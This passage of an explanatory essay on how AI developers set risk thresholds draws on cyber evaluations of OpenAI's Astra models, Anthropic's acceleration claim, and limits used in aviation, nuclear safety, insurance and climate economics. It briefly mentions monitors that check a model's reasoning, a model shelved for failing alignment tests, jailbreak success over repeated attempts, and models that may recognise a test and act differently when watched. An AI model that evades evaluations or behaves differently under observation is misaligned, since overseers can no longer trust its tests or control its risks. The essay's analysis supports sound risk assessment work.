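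Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's work that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Cotra is at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version. Most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed it by July. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. This is not quite the threshold, because Anthropic compares its speed with a period when AI contributed little.

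On November 10, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had published a safety document for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it did not think had met the threshold by itself. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. The policy lets Anthropic count expected progress as well as progress it has already seen. This makes sense because a benchmark can show that research has sped up only after it has done so.

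But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations even for people who could read it. Ruth and Peter would have to take the company's word, which would be especially hard for Peter.

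### OpenAI's "Critical" rating for Astra

OpenAI's cyber threshold had more visible effects. A model reaches the Critical level if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) says the company could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it was still developing. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before.

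OpenAI acted before it was sure. It moved the model into isolated test environments with restricted network access, strengthened the protection of its weights, and paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements. It also began using automatic monitors to check the model's written reasoning, including during training, so that staff could interrupt risky behaviour. Before using GPT-6 Astra internally, OpenAI required it to pass an alignment evaluation, which tests roughly whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

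The UK's AI Security Institute later tested GPT-6 Astra and a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that had taken five months to build. Earlier networks of this kind had contained a deliberate weak path for a model to find. This one had none, and the security firm SpecterOps helped to build it. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these results:

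| Model | Completed runs in which it broke in | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. This was a rare case of an outside body testing a company's judgement about a threshold and agreeing with it. However, a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended, and nobody was defending the network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) also stresses that the models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with them.

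That last point is right for a capability threshold, which is supposed to measure the model before safeguards. A release decision depends on both the model's capability and its safeguards. OpenAI reports that, on its own set of attempts to trick the model into helping with a cyberattack, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a big improvement, but attackers can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI watches suspicious accounts, so the true figure could be much lower or higher. Ruth and Peter should ask how often a determined attacker succeeds in a week, rather than how often the model refuses a single request.

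OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November with a Critical rating. Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches the Critical threshold can still be released, because reaching it halts development only until the company has specified suitable safeguards. The threshold did lead OpenAI to change its security, its monitoring and some of its schedule. Judging whether those changes were enough requires an assessment of the remaining risk, which the Critical rating doesn't provide.

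OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it because, according to its safety chief, Saachi Jain, the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The problem was the model's behavior, not its capabilities, so a committee that relied only on capability thresholds would have had no rule that applied.

### Finding out what a model can really do

A threshold is only as reliable as the test behind it, because a careless test makes a model look safer than it is. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. These included letting the model write out its reasoning before it answers, and best-of-N, which means letting it try several times and keeping the best attempt. A model that succeeds in 10% of single attempts will succeed at least once in ten independent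 attempts about 65% of the time, and a criminal can easily make ten attempts. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models, but it began tracking such gaps.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that his team had expected Zero Energy to "hold for a lot longer". The test took five months to develop, and the two strongest models passed it the first time they took it. It can still show that a weaker model falls short, but it can no longer show whether the next Astra is better than the last one. Some harder tests remain. In Irregular's assessment, GPT-6 Astra solved none of the top-level challenges and 30% of the medium ones, compared with 15% of the medium ones for GPT-5.6 Sol. Any company that commits to thresholds is also committing to keep developing new tests or buying them from somebody else.

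Models can also cross a threshold between tests. Anthropic tried to allow for this in its first policy with a buffer, so that its evaluations would give warning before a model had scaled up sixfold. The company later found that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer, and that its methods couldn't predict that far ahead with confidence. It relied on rough predictions instead.

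### Starting from a limit on risk

Koessler and colleagues think companies should decide where to set a capability threshold by first stating how much risk is too much. For example, a company might set a risk threshold under which the chance of criminals using the model to cause a certain amount of damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points.

They argue that a company that writes down a limit in advance will find it harder to persuade itself that whatever it finds is acceptable. Measuring different dangers on the same scale also lets the company spend its safety budget where it reduces the most harm. The company can replace a safeguard when a better one appears, whereas a rule that names a particular safeguard may lock in one that people chose too early. They add that the public can have a view on a limit on harm, but hardly on a score on a set of hacking puzzles.

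The main drawback is still the quality of the estimates, which sometimes differed more than tenfold between human and simulated experts in the extortion study. Koessler and colleagues add that a firm limit gives people an incentive to produce low estimates, and that someone must decide how to weigh the harm against the model's benefits and the cost of safeguards. They therefore want the limit to inform decisions without automatically determining them. They would use it mainly to help set capability thresholds, much as American nuclear regulators use such limits to choose safety measures.

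Few companies have stated in figures how much risk they would tolerate. SaferAI found this to be one of the most common failings when it scored the frameworks of twelve companies in 2025 against 65 criteria based on risk management in other industries. Total scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Anthropic's current recommendations for biology have the same gap. Under them, developers should make a "strong argument" that users will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm, but nobody has specified how large an increase counts as significant.

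The calculation is easy. Suppose experts have estimated how much the committee's model would add to yearly losses from extortion if it scored 20%, 40% or 60% on a benchmark, and the committee will accept at most $150 million in added losses a year. These figures are invented.

| Benchmark score | Best estimate of added loss | If the true losses are double | If the true losses are half |
|---|---|---|---|
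| 20% | $50 million | $100 million | $25 million |
| 40% | $130 million | $260 million | $65 million |
| 60% | $230 million | $460 million | $115 million |
| Score at which the loss reaches $150 million | 44% | about 26% | None up to 60% |

In the best estimate, the loss reaches the limit at a score between 40% and 60%. The loss rises by $100 million over that range, and the committee can allow only $20 million of the rise, so the threshold is a fifth of the way along, at 44%. If the true losses are double, the same method puts the threshold between 20% and 40%, at 20 + 20 × (150 − 100) ÷ (260 − 100), or about 26%. If they are half, the loss stays below the limit at every score up to 60%.

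An error by a factor of two would be a good result for this kind of estimate, yet it moves the threshold from 44% to 26% or off the end of the table. So nobody should treat 44% as a measurement. Ruth and Peter can at least use it to work out what they disagree about. If Peter wants 26%, he can say that he thinks the losses are twice the best estimate, or that he would tolerate only half as much harm, since a limit of $75 million with the original losses gives the same threshold. Ruth can ask which he means, because the evidence bears only on the size of the losses.

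They might also use both figures. Once a model scored 26%, the company would add cheap safeguards, such as limits on suspicious accounts, and pay for the trial with beginners. Once a model scored 44%, it would restrict the release unless the trial had shown that the losses were lower than expected. This leaves a margin for error, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, recommended in 2025 for thresholds on intolerable risks. The margin might have to be wider, because scores can rise sharply from one model to another. On CyScenarioBench, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27%, just above the first threshold, and GPT-6 Astra scored 59%, far above the second. A company using these thresholds would therefore need the stronger safeguards ready as soon as a model crossed the lower one.

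The same table can show when a safeguard stops being enough. Suppose the safeguards prevent 60% of the added loss. A model that scores 60% would then add $92 million a year instead of $230 million, which is within the $150 million limit. The safeguards would be enough until the loss without them reached $375 million, since 40% of that is $150 million. If losses kept rising by $5 million for each extra percentage point, as they do between scores of 40% and 60%, they would reach $375 million at a score of 89%. But the experts gave no estimates above 60%, and losses were already rising faster between 40% and 60% than at lower scores, so the real threshold is probably below 89%. The committee should ask for estimates at higher scores before it relies on that figure.

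The rule also needs to cover unclear results, which Anthropic's experience suggests will be common. If the trial doesn't show whether the model helps beginners, Ruth will want to release the model and Peter will want to treat the threshold as crossed. Ruth might accept restrictions that expire after 90 days unless a better test confirms the danger, and Peter might accept the expiry date if the company has to start that test straight away.

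## Borrowing standards of tolerable harm from other hazard fields

The committee's limit of $150 million in added losses was invented. Regulators of aircraft, reactors and chemical plants have had to choose real limits and have published their reasons. Neither Ruth nor Peter helped choose those limits, so each may find them easier to accept than a limit the other proposes.

### Aviation

In aircraft certification, "catastrophic" is a class of failure with a maximum allowed probability. The classes below are slightly simplified from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance for large aeroplanes.

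| Class | What the failure does | Highest allowed chance per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Gives the crew slightly more work | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Gives the crew much more work, and may injure people | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Seriously injures or kills a few people on board | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Kills many people, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

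The one-in-a-billion limit comes from the accident record. Older airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of those. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse, so they limited all such failures combined to one per 10 million flight hours. They then made the admittedly arbitrary assumption that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and gave each an equal share of the limit, or one per billion flight hours.

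Engineers can't confirm a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours by flying the aircraft, because they would need about three billion hours without a failure to be 95% confident of meeting it. Instead, they calculate the risk from the failure rates of the parts. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. The guidance also forbids any design in which a single failure could be catastrophic, however low its calculated probability.

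The method depends on classifying each failure correctly. Boeing's 737 MAX had software, called MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down. Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as only "major" because it assumed that pilots would quickly correct it. Unwanted activations then contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

### Nuclear power

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen, was the first to apply probabilities to reactor risk. It estimated that the core of an American reactor would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. Its summary also compared reactors with other dangers, and estimated that 100 reactors were about as likely to kill 1,000 people as falling meteorites were.

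Critics objected that this comparison left out cancers that would appear years later. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed the study's methods but concluded that it had greatly understated its uncertainty. The group couldn't tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. By the end of 2011, after Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, five cores had melted in roughly 14,500 reactor-years worldwide, or about one per 3,000 reactor-years. This record isn't a fair test of a study of two American plants, but three of the five cores melted because of the same tsunami, and shared causes like that are easy to underestimate.

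Nuclear analysts kept the study's methods. Touzet and colleagues describe the three levels at which they now work: how often the core is damaged, how often radioactive material then escapes, and how that material affects people and the environment outside the plant.

Britain bases its limits on the risk to the individual rather than on the reactor. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), published by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, sets out three regions of risk.

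| Region | Chance per year that an exposed member of the public dies | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 10,000 | The activity has to change or stop, barring exceptional reasons |
| Tolerable | Between the two limits | It can go on if the risk is as low as reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | The regulator doesn't usually ask for more |

The upper limit for workers is a 1 in 1,000 risk of death a year. HSE justifies the lower limit by comparing it with the risks of ordinary life. A person's risk of death averages about 1 in 100 a year over a lifetime, and in the late 1990s domestic gas killed about one person in 1.5 million each year.

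The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now regulates British nuclear sites, distinguishes "tolerable" risks from "acceptable" ones. People tolerate a risk to get some benefit, and expect somebody to keep reviewing it and reduce it when possible. ONR has turned the three regions into nine numerical targets, but most of these are guidance for its inspectors, and only the limits taken from radiation law are binding. HSE says its own upper limits "rarely bite", because most industries keep risks well below them and public concern usually forces action first.

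HSE first published its policy on nuclear risk on the recommendation of Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. Many experts had considered the risks too uncertain to quantify, and some had said that ordinary people only wanted to believe there was no risk. HSE replied that many people were bothered about nuclear power and ought to have an accurate account of it. People now raise both objections about AI, but they are no stronger in that case.

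### As low as reasonably practicable

The British system relies mainly on a rule for the middle region, known as ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), which goes back to a 1949 court case against the National Coal Board. The owner of a hazard must reduce the risk unless the money, time and trouble needed would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which would reject a safeguard that costs slightly more than it saves. According to HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is obviously disproportionate, but spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously isn't.

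Harder cases depend on what "gross" means, which HSE has never defined exactly. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, dealt with major chemical sites. It valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008 and mentioned a suggestion that costs could reach ten times the benefit before they became grossly disproportionate.

The safeguards in the committee's first example cut expected deaths from eight a year to six. At £1.65 million each, the two deaths prevented are worth £3.3 million a year, so with a factor of ten the company would have to pay up to £33 million a year for the safeguards. Suppose Ruth thinks they would prevent only 0.2 deaths a year and Peter thinks 20. The most the company would have to pay is then £3.3 million a year on Ruth's estimate and £330 million on Peter's. If the safeguards cost £1 million a year, they are below both limits, and the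 committee can adopt them without deciding who is right.

In most industries nobody does this calculation, because inspectors compare a site with established good practice. A new technology may have none, so HSE starts with whatever existing good practice applies, then asks what more the owner could do and why they haven't done it. HSE also warns its staff not to treat a standard as reasonably practicable merely because a few employers have adopted it. On that reasoning, OpenAI's decision to devote 20% more computing to monitoring wouldn't automatically oblige its competitors to do the same, although they would find it harder to call such monitoring impossible.

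If no affordable safeguard exists, even an enormous risk satisfies the rule, because it is already as low as reasonably practicable. The system therefore also needs an upper limit on risk.

### Accidents that kill many people at once

A limit on each person's risk, like an average, can hide a rare disaster. If a technology gives everyone on Earth a one-in-a-million chance of dying each year, that could mean about 8,000 separate deaths every year or a one-in-a-million chance each year that everyone dies together. HSE's limit on individual risk is the same in both cases.

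Regulators use an F-N curve, a graph of how often events that kill N or more people are expected to occur. For example, a chemical plant might have three possible accidents: a small leak that would kill five people and is expected once in 1,000 years, a large leak that would kill 50 and is expected once in 10,000 years, and an explosion that would kill 500 and is expected once in 100,000 years. The height of the curve at each N is the combined frequency of all accidents that kill at least N people. At N = 50, these are the large leak and the explosion, so the combined frequency is 0.0001 + 0.00001 = 0.00011 a year, or about once in 9,100 years.

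HSE's limit is a single point on such a graph. An accident that kills 50 or more people in one event is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. To judge accidents of other sizes, someone has to draw a line through that point. Both axes use logarithmic scales, so a straight line has the form

F = (1/5,000) × (50/N)^a

where F is the highest tolerable frequency and the line has a slope of −a.

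| Deaths, N or more | The imaginary plant | Limit with slope −1 | Limit with slope −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 900 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 50 |
| 50 | 1 in 9,100 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 500 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 |

The plant is within all the limits on the first line. On the second, its explosion is five times too frequent.

If the line has a slope of −1, an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be ten times rarer, so frequency times deaths stays the same. With a slope of −2, it has to be a hundred times rarer. Someone who prefers the steeper line thinks that 500 deaths in one accident are worse than 500 deaths spread over ten accidents. One reason to think so is that a very large accident can overwhelm hospitals or destroy a whole town. The main objection is that the steeper line makes it worth more to save a person who would have died in a crowd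 than one who would have died alone.

Countries disagree about this. The traditional Dutch guideline for industrial sites has a slope of −2 and starts from a much lower point. At 50 deaths, its limit is 1 in 2.5 million a year, 500 times stricter than HSE's. HSE's withdrawn guidance for chemical sites used a slope of −1. In it, HSE noted that recent research had questioned building an aversion to large accidents into the formula, and preferred to compare sites by expected deaths. But HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes its solicitor's advice that judgements of gross disproportion should take account of many people dying at once.

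California's SB 53 also uses the number 50 but gives no frequency. *The Frontier Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026), a federal bill, uses the same casualty figure. A developer can therefore work out which disasters it must assess, but not how unlikely they must be. *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, November 18, 2026), a British parliamentary report, listed defining harms and acceptable risks first among the gaps in AI regulation.

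HSE's figure came from a study of the oil and chemical installations on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary, and from a political judgment about the results. Parliament discussed them, and ministers decided that the risk, after improvements, was just tolerable. HSE therefore warns that the limit applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit even dam bursts or crushes in football stadiums, so it would be rash to assume that it suits AI.

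If the committee extends the gentler line to eight billion deaths anyway, the limit is about 1 in 800 billion a year. Ruth, the optimist on the committee, puts the chance of extinction at 0.01%. Spread over a century, that is about 1 in a million a year, or 800,000 times the limit. The line has been extended too far from Canvey Island to be taken literally, but thinking the chance is tiny is clearly not the same as thinking it is tolerable.

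F-N curves also show that a hazard can get worse even if the equipment stays the same. In its chart for a waste plant, the Hong Kong Environmental Protection Department gives 6.42 expected deaths per million years, rising to 8.48 with proposed developments, presumably because more people would be nearby. An AI model could likewise become more dangerous without being updated, as more hospitals and power companies come to depend on it.

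### Two scales for asteroids

Astronomers use the Torino scale to describe asteroid risk to the public, and a separate scale among themselves. The Torino scale gives an asteroid a whole number from 0 to 10, based on its chance of hitting Earth in the next century and the energy of the impact. Each number has a short description. Both 8 and 10 mean that a collision is certain, but an 8 would cause local destruction, while a 10 could threaten civilisation.

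The Palermo scale compares the asteroid with the ordinary background risk from others:

P = log₁₀(p ÷ (f × T))

Here p is the chance of impact, T is the number of years until the possible impact, and f is the yearly frequency of impacts at least as energetic. Astronomers estimate f as 0.03 × E^(−0.8), where E is the impact energy in megatons of TNT. A result of 0 means the asteroid is as threatening as the background risk over those T years, and a result of −2 means it is 1% as threatening.

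On February 18, 2025, NASA put the chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in December 2032 at 3.1%, the highest it had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. The impact energy would have been about 7.8 megatons, which gives a background frequency, f, of about 0.0058 impacts a year. With 7.8 years to go, f × T was 0.045, and the Palermo value, P, was the logarithm of 0.031 ÷ 0.045, or about −0.17. The chance of this impact was therefore about two-thirds of the background chance of an impact at least as energetic over the same period. The asteroid's Torino rating was 3, which means at least a 1% chance of a collision capable of local destruction and a likely return to 0 after more observations. By February 24, the chance of impact had fallen to 0.004%, the Torino rating to 0, and the Palermo value to about −3.

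AI companies could keep the two scales separate, as astronomers do. Astronomers could calculate the risk from 2024 YR4 without first arguing about whether it was "catastrophic", and the public got a label with advice attached. Companies could also compare a risk with a background level. In the extortion example, the $228 million uplift is 2.28 times the $100 million baseline, and the base-10 logarithm of that ratio is 0.36. But an entirely new harm would have no background to divide by. Assessors also can't assume that an AI model will behave the same way whether or not it is being watched, as an asteroid does, because the model may recognise a test.

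### Pricing disasters that have not happened

Insurers also have to estimate what a disaster will cost before it happens. Hurricane Andrew cost them about $15.5 billion in 1992 and bankrupted 11 of them, partly because they had relied on their own records from a quiet period. Most insurers now use catastrophe models.

A hurricane model simulates thousands of years of storms. For each storm, it estimates the damage to each insured building from the wind speed there, then applies the terms of the insurance policies to calculate the loss. In 10,000 simulated years, the 100th largest loss is the amount that losses have about a 1% chance of reaching or exceeding in a year. Calculating this probability for every amount gives a curve of exceedance probabilities. The European Union requires insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200.

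Terrorism is closer to AI misuse, because attacks are rare and the attackers choose their targets. Insurers can't simulate thousands of years of terrorist attacks with much confidence, so they often estimate the loss from a specified attack instead, such as a truck bomb of a certain size at a certain address. Carpenter (2026) points out in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes that it require the same for the most severe AI risks.

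For example, the government might describe an AI-assisted attack that cuts off power to three states for ten days in January, and require every large insurer to report what it would have to pay. Ruth and Peter disagree about how likely such an attack is, but both could accept the total because it is calculated as if the attack had happened. For the same reason, the method's main limitation is that the committee would learn how severe the attack would be, but not how likely it is.

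Insured losses are also only part of the harm, because they leave out uninsured homes and most of the value of a life. An insurer can't lose more than its capital, so a disaster ten times that size costs its shareholders no more than one that just bankrupts it. Insurance prices are therefore better evidence about the risk of a week of power outages than about the outcomes Peter fears most.

### A common hazard scale for AI

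In November 2026, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposed that the US government set hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires. The standards agency NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would write the scale together and publish it within six months. It would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Federal examiners based inside AI companies would check the safeguards while the models were still in development.

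The proposal uses two existing scales as examples. The Department of Energy sorts nuclear facilities by how far the consequences of an accident could reach, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has four biosafety levels for laboratories, with the strictest for viruses such as Ebola. Both set precautions according to what could go wrong, so a laboratory that works with Ebola doesn't have to prove that its chance of a leak is below some number.

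A scale like this would fix one problem with company thresholds, which is that a model good at extortion can trigger OpenAI's rules and none of Anthropic's. It is also easier to implement than a limit on risk. But the proposal sets no tolerable frequency for any kind of harm, so it would leave open how much danger is acceptable after a developer has put the required safeguards in place. Biosafety levels have the same gap, but laboratories' decades of experience with their pathogens help fill it.

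### What does not carry over to AI

AI has no long record of failures. To show from experience, with 95% confidence, that a model's chance of causing a 50-death accident is below 1 in 5,000 a year, a developer would need about 15,000 years of use without such an accident, but developers replace their models within months. Aircraft engineers get round a similar problem by testing parts and combining the results, but an AI model has no parts with known failure rates. Touzet and colleagues attribute this to the fact that developers fit models to data instead of assembling them from designed components.

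Calculations that assume independent failures are unreliable when there is an intelligent adversary. Two aircraft systems that each fail once in 100,000 hours are very unlikely to fail together by chance, but an attacker can wait until one is down and then break the other. A trick that gets past a model's safeguards may also work every time until someone fixes it. Nuclear regulators don't usually rely on a probability for deliberate attacks. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes the attackers that a plant must be able to defeat, including their numbers, weapons and inside help. The AI equivalent would be to require that safeguards hold against a team with a stated budget, skill and number of weeks.

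It's also unclear which unit of activity an AI standard should use. Aviation uses flight hours and nuclear power uses reactor-years. If a failure has a one-in-a-billion chance per flight hour, an airline fleet that flies 10 million hours a year would expect it once a century. If an AI model answered a billion requests a day, the same chance per request would mean a disaster every day on average. Requests are also a poor unit because a request for a poem carries much less risk than one from an agent with control of a power station. The most useful measure is probably the chance per year that a particular release causes the harm, as long as the committee recalculates it when the number of users or the model's access changes.

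The limit also has to account for other developers. HSE's limit is for a single industrial activity, such as one company's chemical site, and the people who live beside one site mostly don't live beside another. But different companies' AI models can put the same people at risk. If 20 models each have a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing a 50-death accident in a year, the combined chance is about 1 in 250. To keep the total at 1 in 5,000, each model's chance would have to be no more than 1 in 100,000, and adding a 21st model would lower that further. Aviation regulators could divide their limit by 100 because they had authority over the whole aircraft. The committee has authority over only one company, so it can set that company's share of the risk but can't keep the total within the limit.

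One British practice does transfer well to AI. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) is stricter about new housing near a chemical plant than about existing housing, because refusing permission costs much less than making changes later. It advises against most new housing where the yearly risk of death is above 1 in 100,000, a tenth of its general upper limit for the public. Similarly, a company can withhold a model more easily than it can recover weights that thousands of people have downloaded, which is a good reason to set a stricter risk limit for releasing weights.

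### Combining limits with fixed requirements

Every industry that Touzet and colleagues examined uses both probability estimates and fixed requirements, which a system passes or fails whatever the estimates are.

| Field | Use of probabilities | Fixed requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Estimates the frequency of core damage, releases and deaths | The plant must survive a set list of accidents, such as a burst coolant pipe combined with the failure of a safety system |
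| Aviation | Rates hazards by likelihood and severity | The aircraft must still be able to climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off |
| Cybersecurity | Simulates yearly losses in dollars | Analysts score known flaws by severity, mostly without regard to the odds of an attack |
| Finance | Estimates the chance of losing more than a set amount | Banks must get through a severe imaginary recession |
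| US Navy submarines | Mainly for new technology, such as lithium-ion batteries | No certification without verified evidence that the hull is watertight and the boat can recover from flooding |

The cybersecurity row is a weaker case than the others because a severity score does not require anyone to act. SUBSAFE, the submarine programme the Navy created after the Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people on board, has the strictest requirements. It does not accept probabilistic estimates for certification, because nobody can verify them.

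British nuclear rules show that a fixed requirement can take account of likelihood. For faults that a plant's designers must plan for, the Office for Nuclear Regulation sets an upper target for the radiation dose to a person outside the site. The target is 1 millisievert if the initial fault is more likely than 1 in 1,000 a year, 10 if it is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and 100 if it is rarer. An engineer needs only a rough estimate of the fault's likelihood to apply the target, and a rough estimate is about all anyone has for many AI risks.

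Touzet and colleagues want AI regulation to combine the two approaches in the same way, with hard guarantees against the worst outcomes and probabilities for the rest. They concede that today's models are too opaque for strong guarantees, and call for research into AI that developers can prove is safe. In the meantime, a company can set fixed requirements for the equipment and staff around a model, which involve ordinary engineering and are easier to check.

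For the committee's model, the limit might be a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing an accident that kills at least 50 people. The fixed requirements might be that no single employee can copy the weights, that the company can cut off any customer within ten minutes, and that a hired team with $1 million and six weeks cannot get the model to run a complete attack on a hospital network. Following aviation's rule against single failures, the team might repeat its test with one safeguard switched off.

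The company would hold back a model that failed any of these requirements, even if its estimated risk was 1 in a million. It would also hold back a model that passed them all but had an estimated risk of 1 in 20,000. Ruth may complain that the estimate is too shaky to block a release by itself. Peter could offer to treat the limit as ONR treats most of its targets, so that a model over it would need a written justification and a search for further safeguards before another vote. He would lose the automatic veto, but he doesn't much trust the estimate either.

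## Handling irreversible, extreme and gradual harm

The limit Ruth and Peter just discussed treats all accidents that kill at least 50 people the same, even one that kills everyone. Peter can object that these outcomes differ in kind, and that the worst may account for nearly all of the expected harm. If he is right, people who stop using the word "existential" may overlook most of the risk.

Greaves uses the 2004 Boxing Day tsunami to illustrate how existential catastrophes differ in kind from other catastrophes. The deaths that made the tsunami a catastrophe were part of the event, whereas most of the loss in an existential catastrophe is the future that humanity would otherwise have had.

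Peter's point about expected harm doesn't depend on future generations, though. These invented figures count only people alive today.

| Outcome | Chance per year | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 deaths | 1 in 100 | 1 |
| 1 million deaths | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| 8 billion deaths | 1 in 10 million | 800 |

The total is 811 expected deaths a year, and almost 99% of it comes from the last row. If the chance of extinction were 1 in a billion instead of 1 in 10 million, that row would contribute 8 deaths and the total would be 19. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish between the two estimates. A safeguard against the two smaller disasters would prevent up to 11 expected deaths a year under either estimate, but whether it deserves priority over work on extinction depends on the chance of extinction, which is the number people know least about.

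### Weitzman's argument about fat tails

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) found the same problem in climate policy. He explained that bigger disasters are less likely but do more harm, so the expected harm depends on whether the probability falls faster than the harm grows. In the table, the step from a million deaths to eight billion multiplies the harm by 8,000. Expected deaths rise from 10 to 800 if the probability falls 100-fold over that step, but drop to 8 if it falls 10,000-fold.

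The tail of a probability distribution is the part that covers extreme outcomes. In a thin tail, the probability falls exponentially or faster as outcomes get more extreme, and in a fat tail it falls more slowly. *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2011) compares a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed distribution for the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide.

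| Warming of at least | Fat tail | Thin tail |
|---|---|---|
| 3°C | 50% | 50% |
| 4.5°C | 15% | 15% |
| 6°C | 6% | 2% |
| 8°C | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| 10°C | 1.4% | 0.00007% |

The two agree about the outcomes that scientists know most about, but at 10°C they differ by a factor of 20,000.

Weitzman also gave a reason to expect fat tails. Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve, but people have to estimate its width from past data. A forecast that accounts for this uncertainty averages over all the widths the data allow, including some very wide ones. That average has a fat tail, even though every curve in it has a thin one. More data improve the middle of the forecast much faster than the extremes, because extreme events are so rare.

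Weitzman combined this with a common assumption in economics, that the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as people's consumption approaches zero. The expected benefit of preventing a disaster then becomes infinite, and society would have to give up nearly all its income to prevent it. He called this result the dismal theorem. He didn't take the infinity literally, and his own model set a minimum level of consumption.

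His work was about the climate, but he named "runaway rogue computers" among other disasters that might deserve a similar analysis.

### The replies

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, answered that the tail has to be very fat, not just fat, and the harm has to grow without limit. He thought the second condition was unrealistic. Under Weitzman's assumption, the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that might destroy all consumption, even if the chance of a collision were one in 10 billion or unimaginably smaller. But real societies accept a tiny chance of ruin when removing it would be extremely expensive.

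In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck (2010) compared a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed forecast, with and without a cap on the harm. Both forecasts gave about a 10% chance of at least 4.5°C of warming. For each, he calculated the average value of an extra unit of consumption, relative to a value of 1 with no warming. A higher average means a stronger case for limiting warming. Without a cap, the average is 13 for the thin-tailed forecast and infinite for the fat-tailed one. With a cap, both averages are finite, and the thin-tailed forecast can have the higher one.

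Here are the results of Pindyck's formulas for two possible caps.

| Where the value stops rising | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 8°C | 12.2 | 11.0 |
| 15°C | 13.0 | 17.0 |

These results also support Weitzman's reply to his critics. He said the real problem was that the answer depends on choices nobody can justify, such as where to put the cap, and he called the infinity a "side show". Pindyck agreed that no data he knew of could show which kind of tail was right.

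For AI, the committee can easily avoid the infinity by counting only the deaths of people alive today, which caps the loss at about eight billion lives. The total could still fall anywhere between 19 and 811. If the committee also counts future generations, the cap is much higher and depends on how many people would have lived and how much their lives should count.

Weitzman thought that someone who finds a fat tail and a thin one equally likely should lean towards the fat one, because wrongly assuming a thin tail would be much worse than wrongly assuming a fat one. If the committee gives the totals of 811 and 19 an even chance of being right, the average is 415, about half the higher total but nearly 22 times the lower one. Ruth can object that averaging gives most of the influence to whoever is most alarmed. Suppose a third member puts the chance of extinction at 1 in 10,000 a year, and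 the others think there is only a 1% chance that she is right. Her view alone would add 8,000 expected deaths to the total.

### Four ways to handle the extreme outcomes

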